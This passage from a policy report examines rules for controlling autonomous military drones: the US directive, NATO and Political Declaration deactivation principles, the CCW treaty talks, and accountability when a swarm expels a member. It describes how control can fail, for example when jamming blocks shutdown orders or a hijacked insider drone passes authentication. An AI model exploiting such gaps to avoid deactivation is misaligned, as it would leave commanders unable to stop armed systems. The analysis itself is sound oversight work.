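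The directive gives no numerical threshold, such as one in a thousand, but it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The Pentagon may therefore have figures for particular weapons, but outsiders cannot check them. The directive also requires monitoring to find out when a change in the weapon or its surroundings calls for new tests. This monitoring may not always happen in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned ten officials about ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey measured them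 against a separate memo on responsible AI, not Directive 3000.09.

The June memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without federal knowledge and approval. A manufacturer could therefore not keep a private shutdown code for its drones. The rule does not cover allies, so the two countries would need a separate agreement on whether an Estonian commander could hold a code for an American drone in his swarm.

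### Governability at NATO and in the Political Declaration

The directive also includes five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that systems must be "governable", meaning that the department must be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. NATO adopted nearly the same principle, governability, in its 2021 AI strategy. AI applications must allow people to take steps "such as disengagement or deactivation of systems" when those systems behave in unintended ways.

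The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, is not legally binding. It says states should have safeguards against failure, including the ability to respond to unintended behaviour, and gives "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" as examples of such a response.

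That flexibility is reasonable, because shutting down a drone over a town may be worse than flying it home. The weak point in all three texts is the trigger, which is unintended behaviour. As with behavioural tests, a spying insider may show none, while a sound drone may show plenty in a crosswind. The texts require the ability to act once behaviour has gone wrong, but give no guidance on how much evidence of that a commander needs.

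They also require only the ability to deactivate. A drone with a working shutdown circuit formally satisfies them, even if a jammer blocks the shutdown order. The mine protocol is stricter in this respect because it limits how many mines may still work, and that limit doesn't depend on an order getting through.

### The Geneva negotiations

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than a decade. In September 2026 a group of government experts reached consensus on a set of elements for a possible instrument, without deciding whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Two proposals for turning the elements into a treaty followed:

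| | Seven states | Ambassador Schialer of Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Date | By 14 October | 23 October |
| Negotiating time | 25 days in 2027 | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 |
| Draft protocol due | 2027 | 2028 |

The seven states were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Their proposal left specific bans and restrictions to the negotiations. Schialer was due to chair the committee that would handle the question at the CCW's review conference in November. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

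The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference replaced it with "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend its legal form. A binding protocol remains possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

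The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. The 163 votes in New York are a poor measure of support for a binding protocol, because only 128 states belong to the CCW and a state can vote for talks without committing itself to the result.

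Coverage of the September elements has concentrated on their legal form. What the main parties have said about deactivation over the years is a better guide to what a protocol might require:

- The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. For the others, its position since 2021 has been that people must be able to supervise them, intervene in time and deactivate them.

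- China proposed in 2022 to ban only weapons that combine five features, one of which is that nobody can terminate them once they have started. A weapon with an off switch would escape that ban, even if the switch depended on a radio link that an enemy could jam.

- The United States, in a 2018 paper for the expert group, counted self-destruction and self-deactivation among the humanitarian benefits of autonomy in weapons.

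- Russia has long argued that existing law is enough.

The United States and the ICRC therefore both favour weapons that can be stopped, but disagree about whether other states should be able to hold a government to that commitment. National policy is easier to keep up to date than a binding international rule. A failure rate that diplomats set in 2028 might suit that year's drones but be far too lax or too strict for those of 2035, whereas the American directive is now due for review every year. But a government can also quietly loosen its own policy. When the Pentagon revised its directive in 2023, no ally had a say in whether the sentence on lost communications stayed in the policy section. In a coalition swarm, Estonian commanders need to know what a partner's armed drone will do when its link fails, and a binding rule would let them rely on more than the partner's current policy.

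The mine protocol shows that CCW states can agree on numerical standards, but mines are easier to test than drones. A laboratory can test thousands of identical mines past day 120 and count the ones that still work. A drone's behaviour after it loses its link depends on software that its owner may change every month.

### A group that turns on its own member

None of the American or NATO texts contains a rule on how far one machine may trust another. The closest is the duty to resist interference by unauthorised parties. An insider falls outside that wording and also passes key-based authentication, because its messages come from an authorised member. Still, the directive lists spoofing, enemy cyber attacks and supply chain infiltration among the possible causes of failure, so a designer who ignored the possibility of a captured partner would struggle to argue that they had minimised failures.

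No provision deals expressly with a group that expels or disables its own member either, but some general ones would apply. The directive covers force against "materiel targets", meaning equipment, and does not specify whose equipment. Read literally, it would treat the steps that an armed group can take against its own drone like this:

| Step | Probable treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
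| Ignoring the drone or revoking its credentials | No specific rule, because the group uses no force |
| Jamming it | Exempt from senior review, as non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Shooting it down under an operator's supervision, to protect the other drones | Exempt from senior review, as the defence of deployed uncrewed craft |
| Shooting it down with no operator supervising | Senior officials must approve the system before development and again before fielding |

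The drafters presumably had enemy equipment in mind, so a lawyer could dispute any of these rows. The first row is the most troubling in practice because expelling the only scout can wreck a mission as thoroughly as shooting it down. Yet a group could acquire the power to expel members without anyone treating that as a decision about force. If the weapon needed a review originally, a new voting rule might count as a substantial change to its algorithms, which would require another review.

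Expulsion can also conflict with governability. An armed drone keeps its warhead after the group revokes its credentials. If the same key change cuts off the channel for shutdown orders, the drone becomes harder to deactivate just when there is most reason to stop it. The drone should be disarmed before its credentials are revoked, or the shutdown system should have its own keys.

The law of war has a similar gap. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. An army that shoots down its own broken drone is probably not making an attack, so the detailed rules on attacks may not apply. It must still take constant care to spare civilians, as in any military operation, because falling wreckage could hit them. If an enemy has hijacked the drone, shooting it down looks much more like an attack on the adversary, but the group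 may not know whether the drone is hijacked or just broken.

### Who answers for the decision

A drone cannot be held responsible for what it does. The June memorandum describes the chain of command as a succession of individuals, and the directive assigns duties to the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon. When one drone expels another, it is therefore applying a rule that a person gave it. Responsibility is still difficult to assign, because several people had a part in the rule.

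The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a sufficiently autonomous weapon could leave no one who can fairly be blamed for its actions. The programmers may have warned that its behaviour was unpredictable, the commander did not choose the particular act, and punishing a machine is pointless. This objection is weaker for a swarm that expels drones by vote, because someone chose the threshold, and it is possible to predict roughly how many sound drones the swarm will wrongly expel, even if not which ones. If the rule wrongly expels 2% of sound drones on each mission, a unit that flies 200 missions with ten sound drones each will wrongly expel about 40. An officer who approved that rule accepted those expulsions and cannot call each one an unforeseeable accident.

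The reply depends on someone having measured the 2% rate, and an enemy who learns the rule can raise that rate. Sparrow's objection regains some force when the trust score comes from software that keeps learning, because the rule that expels a drone in June may differ from the one the officer approved in May.

Suppose a swarm votes out its only scout by mistake, and the two bombers then hit the wrong building. Responsibility could be divided like this:

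| Person | What he or she should answer for |
|---|---|
| Designer | Whether the voting rule works as described |
| Tester | Whether the stated error rate is honest, and covers jamming and colluding insiders |
| Officer who approved the rule | Whether the threshold suits the mission |
| Commander who launched the swarm | Whether the bombers should have been free to attack without a scout |

The last question is the most important, because the expulsion alone harmed nobody. The directive's duty to stop or ask should have applied once the group could no longer find its target reliably. Dividing responsibility this finely also risks leaving nobody accountable. The Tornado shootdown had eight contributory factors, and according to the American account, the crew that fired had broken no rule. Naming in advance one officer who is accountable for the group's rules on expulsion would give that officer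 a reason to ask about the error rate before launch, though it would not settle who was guilty.

The test of responsibility is simpler for states than for individuals. Under the amended mine protocol, each party is responsible for all the mines it has used, including those whose mechanisms failed. By the same reasoning, a country that launches an armed drone should remain responsible for it after the swarm expels it.

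In a coalition, a drone that the swarm expels may belong to another country. If an Estonian drone wrecks a Finnish one on a NATO operation, Finland probably cannot claim the cost, because NATO members waive most claims against one another for damage to military equipment under their 1951 status-of-forces agreement. The waiver covers only financial claims, so the two countries would have to agree before the mission on whether the Estonian commander has the right to let his swarm wreck a Finnish drone.

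Any inquiry will need records, and the directive requires methods and data sources that the relevant staff can audit, so the group should store the votes, the version of the rule in force and the evidence behind each accusation. The expelled drone's records may be lost with it, which would leave investigators with only the logs of the drones that voted. If one of those drones was the insider, both its accusation and its log may be false.
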